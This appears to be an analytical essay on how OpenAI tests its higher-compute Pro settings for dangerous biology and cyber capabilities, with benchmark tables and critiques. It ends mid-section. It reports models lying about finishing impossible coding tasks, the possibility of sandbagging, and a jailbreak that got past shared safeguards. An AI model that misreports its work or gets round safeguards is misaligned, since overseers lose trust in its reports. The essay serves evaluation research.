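If "all models" includes Pro, Pro scored below 42% on ProtocolQA and between 63% and 80% on the tacit-knowledge test, where the older o3 still did best. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, so either parallel compute didn't improve the score or OpenAI was treating Pro and the standard setting as one model. These results don't suggest that Pro was far more dangerous in biology than the standard setting. OpenAI wrote that parallel compute can improve performance, but it is unclear from these results which evaluations it had in mind.

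Small differences on these tests mean little. One point on TroubleshootingBench is fewer than two of the 156 questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested gpt-5-thinking separately, ran each of its evaluations ten times, and scores on its main virology test had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With that much noise, two single runs of the same model would often differ by 2 or 3 points, so detecting a modest gain from Pro would require repeated runs.

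### Behaviour and distance from a threshold

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 Pro involves two inferences that need different evidence. The behavioural inference is that if gpt-5-thinking refuses a harmful request in the standard setting, Pro will refuse it too. The capability inference is that if gpt-5-thinking is below a threshold, Pro is also below it.

A model's score in the standard setting can stand in for its Pro score if adding the largest gain that parallel compute could plausibly bring would still leave it below the score that would indicate a capability threshold. For example, if the threshold score is 60% and the possible gain is 10 points, a model that scores 30% in the standard setting needs no separate Pro test, but one that scores 55% does. OpenAI used this reasoning to explain why it tested Pro on biology. However, the card gives no estimate of the possible gain, so readers can't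 apply the rule to the other domains.

METR's evaluation of gpt-5-thinking shows how a safety margin can cover an untested setting. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 30 minutes for o3. It judged several catastrophic risks unlikely, and expected this to remain true if models improved further by no more than they had from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. If Pro added no more than that, METR's conclusions would cover it. METR also relied on background information from OpenAI, including an assurance that the company knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. OpenAI was launching Pro at the time, and Pro improves performance, so whether the assurance was accurate depends on what counts as "drastically", and a measured figure for Pro would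 have been better.

Distance does not help with behaviour, because the selector can raise or lower the rate of unsafe answers. Each of Pro's samples resembles a standard answer because the weights are shared, but the selector determines which sample the user gets.

Besides refusals, the "safety evaluations" that OpenAI did not rerun cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations, deception and medical answers, all reported in the same part of the card. On known jailbreaks, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output at least 99.5% of the time in each category, so most sets of samples would contain nothing unsafe for a selector to pick. In coding tasks that an obstacle made impossible, it behaved deceptively 17% of the time, so many sets would contain both honest and deceptive answers. A selector that picked the more complete-looking answer could raise that rate, while one that checked claims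 against the evidence could lower it.

Reports on o3-pro show how hard such effects are to guess. The economist Tyler Cowen found that it hallucinated far less than other models, while the benchmark of made-up facts showed hardly any change from o3. Mowshowitz thought there was a modest improvement, partly because o3-pro was more likely to find the right answer. An improvement like that would make Pro safer than its card implies, so OpenAI's proxy claim might have been wrong about hallucination, though in a harmless direction.

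OpenAI had a further defence in biology in case the behaviour inference failed. Its automated monitoring covered all gpt-5-thinking traffic, including Pro. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether a response was safe to show. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biological content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a set of deliberately difficult examples. These filters check the final output, so they work regardless of what the selector does, but they don't address deception or ordinary hallucinations.

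### Cybersecurity tests without Pro

OpenAI didn't say why it tested Pro on biology and not on cybersecurity, but the distance rule may explain the choice. GPT-5 was well short of High in cybersecurity. On the cyber range, a set of five simulated network attacks, gpt-5-thinking solved none without hints. The security firm Pattern Labs found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

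Some of these tests already allowed parallel attempts. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI ran the model 16 times and reported pass@12, which, as in Google's hacking tests, captures most of what parallel sampling could add. Most of the AI self-improvement tests used pass@1, which doesn't credit repeated attempts. For those tests, OpenAI relied only on the model's distance from the risk threshold, which was large in some cases. For example, gpt-5-thinking solved 2% of a set of research and engineering problems that had each held up an OpenAI team for at least a day.

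In the cyber range tests, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, solving one scenario twice in 30 unaided trials. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model's runs were typically shorter. If so, gpt-5-thinking's score depended partly on how soon it stopped, and a different inference setting might have raised it.

ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, solved the same scenario once in 30 trials after failing all 16 in its own system card. If its true success rate were one in 30, it would fail 16 trials in a row 58% of the time, so zero successes was the most likely result even for a system that could already do the task. Neither finding put GPT-5 near the High threshold, because the scenario was easy, but both show that a small budget can produce a low score.

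### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, without publishing safety results for either. In March, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, drew attention to this on the forum LessWrong. (SOTA stands for state of the art.)

They had found this out by accident while evaluating another model, when they ran LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The run cost them $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for OpenAI's own results for comparison, they found no system card for Pro.

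Mahajan and the co-author guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available system for dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) for at least the eight weeks before Opus 4.6 came out. One set of questions about figures is weak support for that guess. Reading figures is a useful research skill, but it is quite different from troubleshooting a virus culture, and the post doesn't give GPT-5.2 Thinking's score on the same questions. The result is a good reason to test Pro on more dangerous tasks, but it doesn't show how Pro would have done on them.

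The published card for GPT-5.4 covered only the standard model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats that model as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and says that it had no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement. Pro runs on the same model, so a better score in biology or cybersecurity could have mattered only for reaching the next level, Critical, or for judging whether the safeguards were strong enough. A separate test of Pro could still have changed the self-improvement classification, though OpenAI evidently thought the model was far from High.

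The behaviour results in that card have another limitation as a guide to Pro. To estimate how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would break OpenAI's content rules in normal use, the company had it generate a new final reply for real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy. People who wait many minutes for a Pro answer probably send different requests from people who use the standard model, so the estimate might not fit Pro even if the two settings answered every request identically. OpenAI could fix this by repeating the test with Pro users' conversations.

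Even the standard setting can change after its system card is published. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's settings and accidentally reduced it for a third. It made another small cut to the default setting on February 3 and reversed the accidental cut on February 4. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Less thinking time will rarely make a model more dangerous, but it can affect refusals.

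### The correction to the LessWrong post

Mahajan and the co-author first presented GPT-5.4 Pro as a separate model that had gone untested. Readers pointed out that OpenAI had explained its position for o3-pro and GPT-5, and that others had criticized that position at the time. In a prominent correction at the top of the post, they now say that Pro "models" are probably scaffolding on top of the Thinking models, that the practice goes back at least to o3-pro, and that they should have researched this more thoroughly. In the comments, one of the two agreed that "system" would have been a better word than "model" in the title.

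The correction removes the suggestion that OpenAI had released an entirely untested model. The remaining complaint is that the strongest system on sale had no published safety results, and most of the discussion was about whether that matters.

One commenter suggested that OpenAI might reason that if it has checked that the underlying model is safe to release, even to someone who builds malicious scaffolding around it, then OpenAI's own scaffolding can't make it unsafe. This is a good argument when the checks include strong scaffolding. But OpenAI says in both the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 cards that its capability results are a lower bound, and that longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability than the tests found. A lower bound on the standard model's capabilities can't establish that every scaffolded version stays below a threshold.

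The same commenter proposed measuring how much the scaffolding adds by querying the ordinary model many times and asking a model to pick the best answer. An outsider can't copy Pro exactly, because OpenAI doesn't show developers the full reasoning behind each answer, and Pro's selector may use it. Asking the model to include a summary of its reasoning in each answer would partly make up for this. The experiment would be cheap, and OpenAI's critics would learn from it whether Pro offers anything that a determined user couldn't get from the ordinary model.

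Another reply argued that evaluations should measure the system, since that is what a dangerous user would have. One commenter thought that only legislation would make companies publish these tests, and described persuading a state representative in Arizona to introduce a transparency bill. A sceptic objected that safety evaluations also measure capabilities, so outsiders who run them may be doing free work for the military.

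### What the price and marketing show

The corrected post argues that OpenAI must believe Pro is much more capable, because the company charges far more for it, lists it as a separate model for developers and advertises it for "maximum performance on complex tasks". *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* reports that developers paid $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, and 12 times as much, $30 and $180, for GPT-5.4 Pro.

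A price that high is better evidence of how much computation the setting uses than of how capable it is. Running many samples takes many times the computation, whether or not the answer improves. o3-pro also cost about ten times as much as o3, yet it scored level with o3 on Epoch AI's index. The marketing shows that OpenAI expects some customers to notice an improvement, which is a reason to measure dangerous capabilities, but neither the price nor the marketing indicates how large the improvement is or which tasks it affects.

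Mahajan and the co-author also compared benchmark scores. The last column here adds Google's upgraded Deep Think, from the figures given earlier.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 48.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% | – |
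| ARC-AGI-2 | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% | – |

The post compared OpenAI's higher-compute setting with Google's standard one. Deep Think had been on sale for three weeks by then, and it beat GPT-5.4 Pro on both tests for which Deep Think's score is available. The claim that Pro was the best system in the world is therefore doubtful, at least for abstract puzzles and for expert questions without tools. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it doesn't show how much Pro adds to the model in OpenAI's card, which is the question in dispute.

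*GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in Epoch AI's tests on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The ordinary GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort also reached 38%, apparently on the same tier, when Epoch counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was right. So on very hard mathematics, Pro did about as well as the ordinary model would with ten attempts and a perfect way to pick the right one. Getting that accuracy without having to pick out the right attempt is most useful to people who can't check the answers themselves, including most people seeking help with biological weapons.

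### Unpublished results and tests nobody ran

Mahajan and the co-author could find no published safety evaluations for GPT-5.4 Pro. The title of their LessWrong post goes further and says the model came out without any. They allowed that OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, but said they would bet significant money that it had not run anything as thorough as the tests in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card. That is a guess, though a reasonable one given what OpenAI had said about GPT-5 Pro.

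| System | Safety evidence OpenAI published | What OpenAI disclosed about testing Pro |
|---|---|---|
| o1 pro | The o1 card, with preparedness tests of an earlier checkpoint | No clear statement |
| o3-pro | A reference to the o3 card | No statement on whether it ran any safety tests |
| GPT-5 Pro | The GPT-5 card | Biological tests run; safety evaluations not rerun |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | No results of its own | Unknown |
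| GPT-5.4 Pro | No results of its own | Unknown |

GPT-5 Pro is the only Pro setting for which we know OpenAI left tests out, because OpenAI said so. Disclosing this made the decision easier to criticize, and a company concerned about its reputation may wrongly conclude that it should say nothing. If OpenAI ran the missing tests but kept the results private, publishing a table would be enough. If it never ran them, it would need to do so, because its own staff were also guessing when they approved the release.

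Cost is a weak excuse for not running behaviour tests. If Pro uses 10,000 billed output tokens per prompt, including reasoning, the output for 10,000 prompts costs $18,000 at the public price of $180 per million tokens, and OpenAI pays less than that. Time may be a bigger obstacle because Pro is slow and release schedules are short, although prompts can run in parallel.

Mahajan and the co-author thought it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed catastrophic risks, largely because OpenAI's classifiers and other protections already covered its models. They objected to the precedent and to the false picture researchers get if published results describe only the second-best system. The delay matters to anyone who uses these results to forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive, even if the release itself was safe.

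### Fast independent assessments

The post mainly proposed that one to three people at an existing organization build a set of tests to run as soon as a company releases a model without a substantive card. The first version could use four existing evaluations: the Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench for biological work by agents, EVM-Bench for attacks on blockchain programs, and Petri, a tool that probes models for misaligned behaviour. The team would publish a report on each release. With more resources, it could design new tests and look inside open models for signs that they were deliberately underperforming. The writers also urged AI companies to agree on common benchmarks and share safety datasets with outside researchers.

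They named cost as the main obstacle, but it seems manageable given what they spent. If each of the four evaluations cost as much as their accidental LAB-Bench run, testing one release would cost $24,000. A team like theirs could have compared GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-5.4 Thinking on these evaluations within days.

Refusals are the harder problem. When SecureBio gave the released version of gpt-5-thinking its biological agent tasks and long-form tasks, the model refused every prompt. SecureBio could measure the model's underlying ability only because OpenAI had supplied a version trained to be helpful regardless of harm. An outside team with ordinary access to Pro would see the refusals and learn little about what Pro could do if someone bypassed them. Refusals would affect multiple-choice tests less, since SecureBio met few there. The proposal would therefore work fairly well for testing knowledge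 and behaviour, but without the company's cooperation it would work badly for the dangerous practical tasks on which a capability threshold often depends.

It also comes too late to affect the release. This matters less for a hosted product than for open weights, because OpenAI can add safeguards to Pro or withdraw it after a bad report.

### Whether to test only Pro

In his response to the GPT-5 card, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should not only include Pro's scores on the charts but also run its preparedness tests exclusively on Pro, except where a test involves time pressure. The tests measure how much a system could help someone do, and Pro is the most capable system OpenAI offers. If Pro scores below the threshold, that result should cover the standard setting as well, so OpenAI would need only one set of results. Google used much the same reasoning when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly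 with Deep Think on.

This works well for tests of hard questions, such as the virology and protocol tests in the GPT-5 card. It also fits OpenAI's main biology concern, a novice who depends on getting a reliable answer. Testing the standard setting and estimating the gain adds a source of error that OpenAI could avoid by testing Pro directly.

Testing only the Pro setting can be misleading on agent tasks. o3-pro did much worse than o3 at agentic coding, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse at hacking with Deep Think on once Google took inference costs into account. If OpenAI had tested only o3-pro, it might have underestimated what users of the cheaper o3 could do. Testing both settings on agent tasks costs more but avoids having to guess which is stronger. Users can also pay for several answers instead of one, and pass@12 on the standard model may be a better measure of hacking ability than pass@1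 on Pro.

A sensible policy would be to run question-answering tests with Pro by default, test agents both with and without Pro, and make repeated attempts wherever an attacker could check the results. For refusals and deception, OpenAI would need to test every setting it sells, because no setting is reliably the worst. In April 2026, OpenAI moved partway toward this policy by saying it would evaluate GPT-5.5 Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards.

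## Selective separate testing of GPT-5.5 Pro

In April 2026, OpenAI replaced its rule for GPT-5 Pro with a more flexible one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), safety results for the standard setting are generally strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

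Unlike the biology exception for GPT-5 Pro, this rule can apply to any risk. But deciding whether Pro could matter on a given test requires estimating how much parallel compute would add to the score, and OpenAI didn't publish any such estimates in the card. Readers can only infer how OpenAI applied the rule from which tests have Pro results.

### Which tests included Pro

Nearly all the published Pro scores are for biology. OpenAI gave exact figures for four biological tests in April. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra biology training, added Pro's scores on three more in June for comparison.

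| Biological test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Difference (points) | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 55.34% | +1.6 | 22.1% (median expert) |
| ProtocolQA | 37.3% | 36.73% | −0.6 | 54% (expert consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 78.3% | 81.67% | +3.4 | 80% (expert consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 49.58% | +5.5 | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) |
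| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.32% | 39.26% | +6.9 | A 30% jump from GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97% |
| Identifying proteins that bind a target | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 | 50% (level of concern) |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.82% | 16.5% | +2.7 | 80% win rate over a free design program |

Outside biology, OpenAI wrote much less about Pro.

| Area | Test | What OpenAI wrote about Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Professional hacking challenges | Not run, because GPT-5.5 had saturated them |
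| Cybersecurity | CVE-Bench | Slightly above earlier models, as was GPT-5.5 |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber range | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity | VulnLMP | Nothing |
| AI self-improvement | All four tests | Nothing |
| Behaviour | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucination, deception | Nothing beyond the general rule |
| Outside evaluations | All | Nothing |

The hacking challenges are the only test that OpenAI said it chose not to run on Pro. For other tests where OpenAI doesn't mention Pro, it may have relied on the proxy, or it may have tested Pro without discussing the result.

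### How much Pro added in biology

Pro scored higher on five of the seven biological tests, with an average gain of 2.7 points across all seven. In the June card, OpenAI puts Pro's inference budget at roughly ten times the standard one. In AISI's main experiment, gains from a tenfold increase in compute ranged from 0.1 points on HealthBench to 11.7 on FrontierMath. The comparison is rough because AISI lengthened its runs instead of adding samples, but it suggests that Pro's effect on biology was modest.

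The tacit knowledge scores may understate the gap a user would see between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro when asking each one once. OpenAI scored both settings by majority vote over 32 samples, so the 78.3% for GPT-5.5 already includes parallel compute, probably more than a single Pro answer uses.

Pro's 0.0% on the protein test is weak evidence about parallel compute, because a test on which both settings score close to zero separates them no better than a saturated one. Each problem offered five proteins, only one of which binds the target, and the model didn't know how many to pick. Someone who knew there was exactly one and guessed at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI counted a success in any of four tries, which would raise that person's score to 59%, above OpenAI's 50% level of concern. The models probably scored near zero because they usually picked several proteins or none.

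SecureBio measured a larger gain for an earlier Pro setting. On its World Class Bio test, 96 open questions that only a handful of experts could answer, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% ± 3.8 points and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% ± 0.8, excluding refusals. A pre-release version of the standard GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% at very high reasoning effort, 10 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, which had been on sale since December. SecureBio reported no score for GPT-5.5 Pro, which might have scored higher than both.

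The June card also shows that Pro performed similarly to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which only approved organizations can use because OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse. Pro scored higher on four of the six tests that OpenAI gave both models, though by less than a point on two of them. OpenAI expected Pro to do better in some areas because Pro had a larger inference budget and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no virology-specific training. If the two have similar biological knowledge, refusals and output filters account for much of the difference in risk between them, but OpenAI published no refusal results for Pro.

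### The biochemistry trigger

OpenAI used the biochemistry test to estimate how much risk GPT-5.5 added beyond that of models already generally available. It had decided beforehand to investigate further if the score rose by 30% between models. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's rise of 1.35 percentage points with that figure, which suggests it meant 30 percentage points. If so, Pro's rise of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking was well below the threshold.

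If OpenAI meant a relative increase of 30%, the threshold was a score of 40.26%, and Pro fell one point short of it. An absolute increase of 30 percentage points is the more natural reading of the card, but that threshold would be very insensitive, since a model could almost double its score without reaching it.

Parallel compute added 6.94 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's score, about five times the 1.35 points that the new underlying model added. Mowshowitz accepted OpenAI's selective testing of Pro in most cases but objected that the comparisons left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers couldn't tell how much had improved between generations. If GPT-5.4 Pro had gained the same 6.94 points over its own standard setting, it would have scored about 37.9%, only 1.35 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Including its score might well have made the new release look less worrying, because customers could already buy GPT-5.4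 Pro.

### Applying the margin argument

These scores make it possible to put numbers on the distance rule from OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 Pro. A finding that the standard setting is below a threshold carries over to Pro if

s + g < T

where s is the standard score, g is the largest gain that Pro could plausibly bring, and T is the score that would change the decision. The largest measured gain on the seven tests is 6.9 points, and SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.2 Pro is 7.0. Doubling that gives a cautious value for g of 14.

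On DNA design, GPT-5.5 scored 66 points below the level that OpenAI considered significant, so a separate Pro test was hardly necessary. On ProtocolQA, it scored 16.7 points below the expert consensus, a wide enough margin to skip the test, but only 4.7 points below the median expert's 42%. A developer that used the median as its threshold would have had to test Pro. When tested, Pro scored lower than the standard setting by less than one question out of 108. Developers can use these margins to decide where a test is needed, and most such tests will probably find nothing alarming.

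On tacit knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 1.7 points below the expert baseline, so a small gain could close the gap. OpenAI tested Pro separately, and it scored above the baseline. A reader with only the GPT-5.5 result and the proxy rule would have wrongly concluded that Pro scored below it.

The largest plausible gain, g, has to come from tests of the same kind as the one in question, preferably with the same way of checking answers. A g of 14 would be too low for hacking, because allowing five attempts instead of one raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 23.8 points on expert-level tasks in AISI's tests.

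### Whether Pro really beat the experts

Pro's lead of 1.67 points over the expert baseline is well within sampling error. The 80% line applies to one set of questions, and another equally difficult set would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions and p is the true accuracy.

OpenAI doesn't state the number of questions, but the June card's scores of 78.3%, 81.1% and 81.67% on this test match 141, 146 and 147 right answers out of 180. With 180 questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 3.0 points, nearly twice Pro's lead over the experts' 80%. A system with a true accuracy of 80% would get 147 or more right about a third of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 78.3% would do so about one time in six. A lead this size would need about 2,200 questions to be statistically significant. The three scores would also fit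 60 questions scored three times, which would make the error larger. The majority vote over 32 samples makes the result more stable from run to run, but it can't correct for the choice of questions. The experts' 80% is also an estimate.

Whether Pro beat the standard setting is a separate matter, and it is easier to test because both settings answered the same questions. Pro got six more of the 180 right. If it fixed six of GPT-5.5's errors and introduced none, a split that lopsided would arise by chance 3% of the time. If it fixed 12 and introduced six, that chance would be 24%. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many errors Pro fixed and how many it introduced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster and less capable model released in May, uses a paired test of this kind for harmful content.

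How OpenAI scores refusals can also move a model across the 80% threshold. GPT-5.5 scored below 80% when OpenAI gave no credit for refusals. But in the May card, OpenAI counts refusals and cautious partial answers as successes to avoid underestimating its models, and says that its recent models score just above 80% on this basis. Overall, both settings seem about level with the experts, and a developer deciding on safeguards should treat them alike.

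### Why the crossing changed no classification

OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in the biological and chemical domain and applying the corresponding safeguards, as it had with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The 80% baseline was one of several indicators and had no formal consequence. As with GPT-5.4 Pro, a better score could have mattered only for deciding whether the model had reached Critical or for judging the safeguards, and matching the experts on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence on either question.

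The same applied to cybersecurity. OpenAI published the most about Pro where the results were least likely to change a classification. A Pro result could have raised the model to High only in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's commentary on that domain doesn't mention Pro.

OpenAI considered High out of reach in that domain, where High means performing like a good mid-career research engineer. Some strong evidence for this comes from a set of problems that had delayed OpenAI's own teams, on which Mowshowitz gives GPT-5.5's score as 1.7%, down from 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A test on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments is less clear. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, but OpenAI didn't say what score would indicate High, so outsiders can't calculate the margin. Parallel compute often helps with hard questions, and finding the cause of a bug in logs and code is a similar task, so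 a Pro score on those bugs would have been more useful than another biology result.

GPT-5.5 Instant runs at low reasoning effort, but OpenAI tested its hacking ability at very high effort and classified it as High on that basis. OpenAI also skipped the self-improvement tests because the stronger GPT-5.5 was already below High. In both cases, OpenAI applied a stronger system's capability result to a weaker one, which requires no estimate of g.

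The same reasoning doesn't hold for behaviour. On the hardest set of artificial biology prompts, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 responded safely 81.3% of the time and the less capable Instant model only 48.1%. Automated monitors raised these figures to 94.9% and 92.3%. The two models are different products, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, but it shows that a less capable system isn't necessarily safer and that output filters can remove most of a large gap in refusals.

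### Saturated hacking tests

OpenAI had a good reason not to rerun the professional hacking challenges with GPT-5.5 Pro. As with GPT-5, OpenAI reported pass@12, which already counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5's score at 96%, up from 88%, so even a perfect Pro result would have added only 4 points. But a saturated test can't establish an upper limit on capability in either setting, so the case against a Critical rating has to rest on harder tests.

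CVE-Bench is too easy for that purpose. The model must find and exploit flaws in real web applications, and OpenAI used 34 of the 40 challenges, without showing the model the source code or describing the flaw. OpenAI scored single attempts, averaged over three runs, because an attacker who fails often is easier to detect. This makes it a reasonable test for Pro, whose selector can turn several uneven samples into one dependable answer. But OpenAI says only that both settings scored slightly above earlier models. Mowshowitz reports a rise from 90% to 93%, or about three more successes in 102 runs.

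On the cyber range, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A pass required one success in 16 trials, so the result includes some of the benefit of parallel attempts. GPT-5.5 failed only the scenario in which the attacker forges a trusted certificate to intercept network traffic. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%, so a higher-compute setting might pass occasionally.

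### VulnLMP and the case against Critical

OpenAI used VulnLMP, an internal test of long-running research into software flaws, to help rule out Critical cyber capability. A model would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 widely used, hardened software, including browsers, along with the source code. It also gave the model a harness, the software around the model, that could keep many lines of investigation going in parallel over long periods.

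OpenAI designed the scoring to exclude false alarms, so a crash counted only as a lead. Stronger evidence required control runs, a reproducible result, and proof of a real security effect through a channel the verifier controlled.

GPT-5.5 worked on some targets for days. It reproduced crashes, explained their causes and found credible memory errors. In its best runs it gained some control over the target's behavior, such as the ability to read or change its memory, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI took this as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one.

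It is unclear whether the result covers Pro. OpenAI mentions "high test-time-compute configurations", which may include Pro, but doesn't name it. The harness probably used far more computation than a single Pro request, so the test seems to cover Pro's inference budget. It may not cover Pro's method, which applies several samples and a selector to one request. According to OpenAI, the model was limited less by breadth of search than by difficulty judging which leads deserved deep investment and how to turn a crash into a usable attack. Better selection might help if an agent consulted Pro on those decisions.

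But it might not help much, since o3-pro and Deep Think did poorly on some agent tasks. GPT-5.5 also fell well short of a complete exploit, so Pro would have had to make a large difference to reach Critical. OpenAI's conclusion is probably right for Pro too, but its text doesn't show this.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of targets, campaigns or tokens, so outsiders also can't tell how rare a success would have to be for the test to miss it. Even a hundred campaigns without a success would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 3%.

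### What outside evaluators found

AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability before release, using a near-final version and one that refused less. According to OpenAI, the model solved 66.7% of expert-level tasks in one attempt and 90.5% within five, compared with 52.4% and 71.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 therefore did about as well in five attempts as GPT-5.5 did in one, although margins of error between 13 and 20 points make this comparison imprecise. If every task had the same 66.7% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 99.6% of them, so a few tasks were probably much harder than the rest.

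GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, in one of ten attempts. The best model had completed it in three of ten, but that difference is too small to rank the two. GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI thought the success on The Last Ones might indicate that GPT-5.5 could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside them.

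Performance was still improving at AISI's limits of 50 million tokens per task and 100 million per network attack. This matters for the margin argument because s was still rising, and nobody had measured where it would stop. Larger token budgets don't explain all of GPT-5.5's progress. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months at a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 later significantly exceeded that trend.

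Irregular's results show a similar gap between occasional and reliable success. In its long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once but succeeded in only 26% of attempts on average. GPT-5.4 solved 5 and averaged 9%. The cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's dangerous biological capabilities compared with a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful regardless of harm. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on its virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. In describing these evaluations, OpenAI names checkpoints of GPT-5.5 but not Pro, so applying the outside results to Pro relies on the same assumption that GPT-5.5 is a good proxy for it.

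That assumption is hardest to defend for deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. At that rate, eight independent samples would include at least one such lie 94% of the time, so Pro's rate would depend heavily on how it selects an answer from its samples.

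Refusals may carry over better from a model to its Pro version. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro each refused about 16% of its World Class Bio questions. This direct comparison gives OpenAI's rule a little support, though it comes from an earlier generation and a test that wasn't designed to measure refusals.

SecureBio also noticed that GPT-5.5's refusals could contain useful material. On a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, the model fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. If Pro's selector merges samples, it could combine these partial answers into a more complete one, even if every sample began with a refusal. Testing GPT-5.5 in the standard setting can't show whether this happens.

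### Safeguards for Pro in the API

OpenAI updated the card on April 24 to describe safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in its API, which developers use to build the models into their own software. A developer with many users can attach a safety identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person and act against them without cutting off the whole application.

OpenAI also arranged to work more closely with customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work or serve coding and related uses. Either OpenAI keeps content that its classifiers flag as a severe cybersecurity risk so its staff can investigate, or the customer shares information about threats. Existing safeguards did not change for most other customers.

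Through the API, a user can run the standard model thousands of times, build a separate selector or call Pro inside an agent. A Pro score can't account for these uses, but monitoring across requests may detect them. However, OpenAI says that developers "can" include the identifier, so an application that leaves it out still mixes its users' requests together. OpenAI also doesn't describe any safeguard specific to Pro, whose individual samples don't appear as separate requests.

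Before release, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak of the shared safeguards that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that the final version blocked every confirmed severe jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns. AISI couldn't check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. Since OpenAI describes the same defences for both settings, a jailbreak that still worked after the changes would probably work on Pro too.

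## Parallel agents and effort settings in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

In June 2026, two months after the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced two more higher-compute settings. Max gives one agent more time to reason, and ultra puts several agents to work on the same task. The GPT-5.6 family has three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of partners. General release followed in July.

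### What max and ultra do

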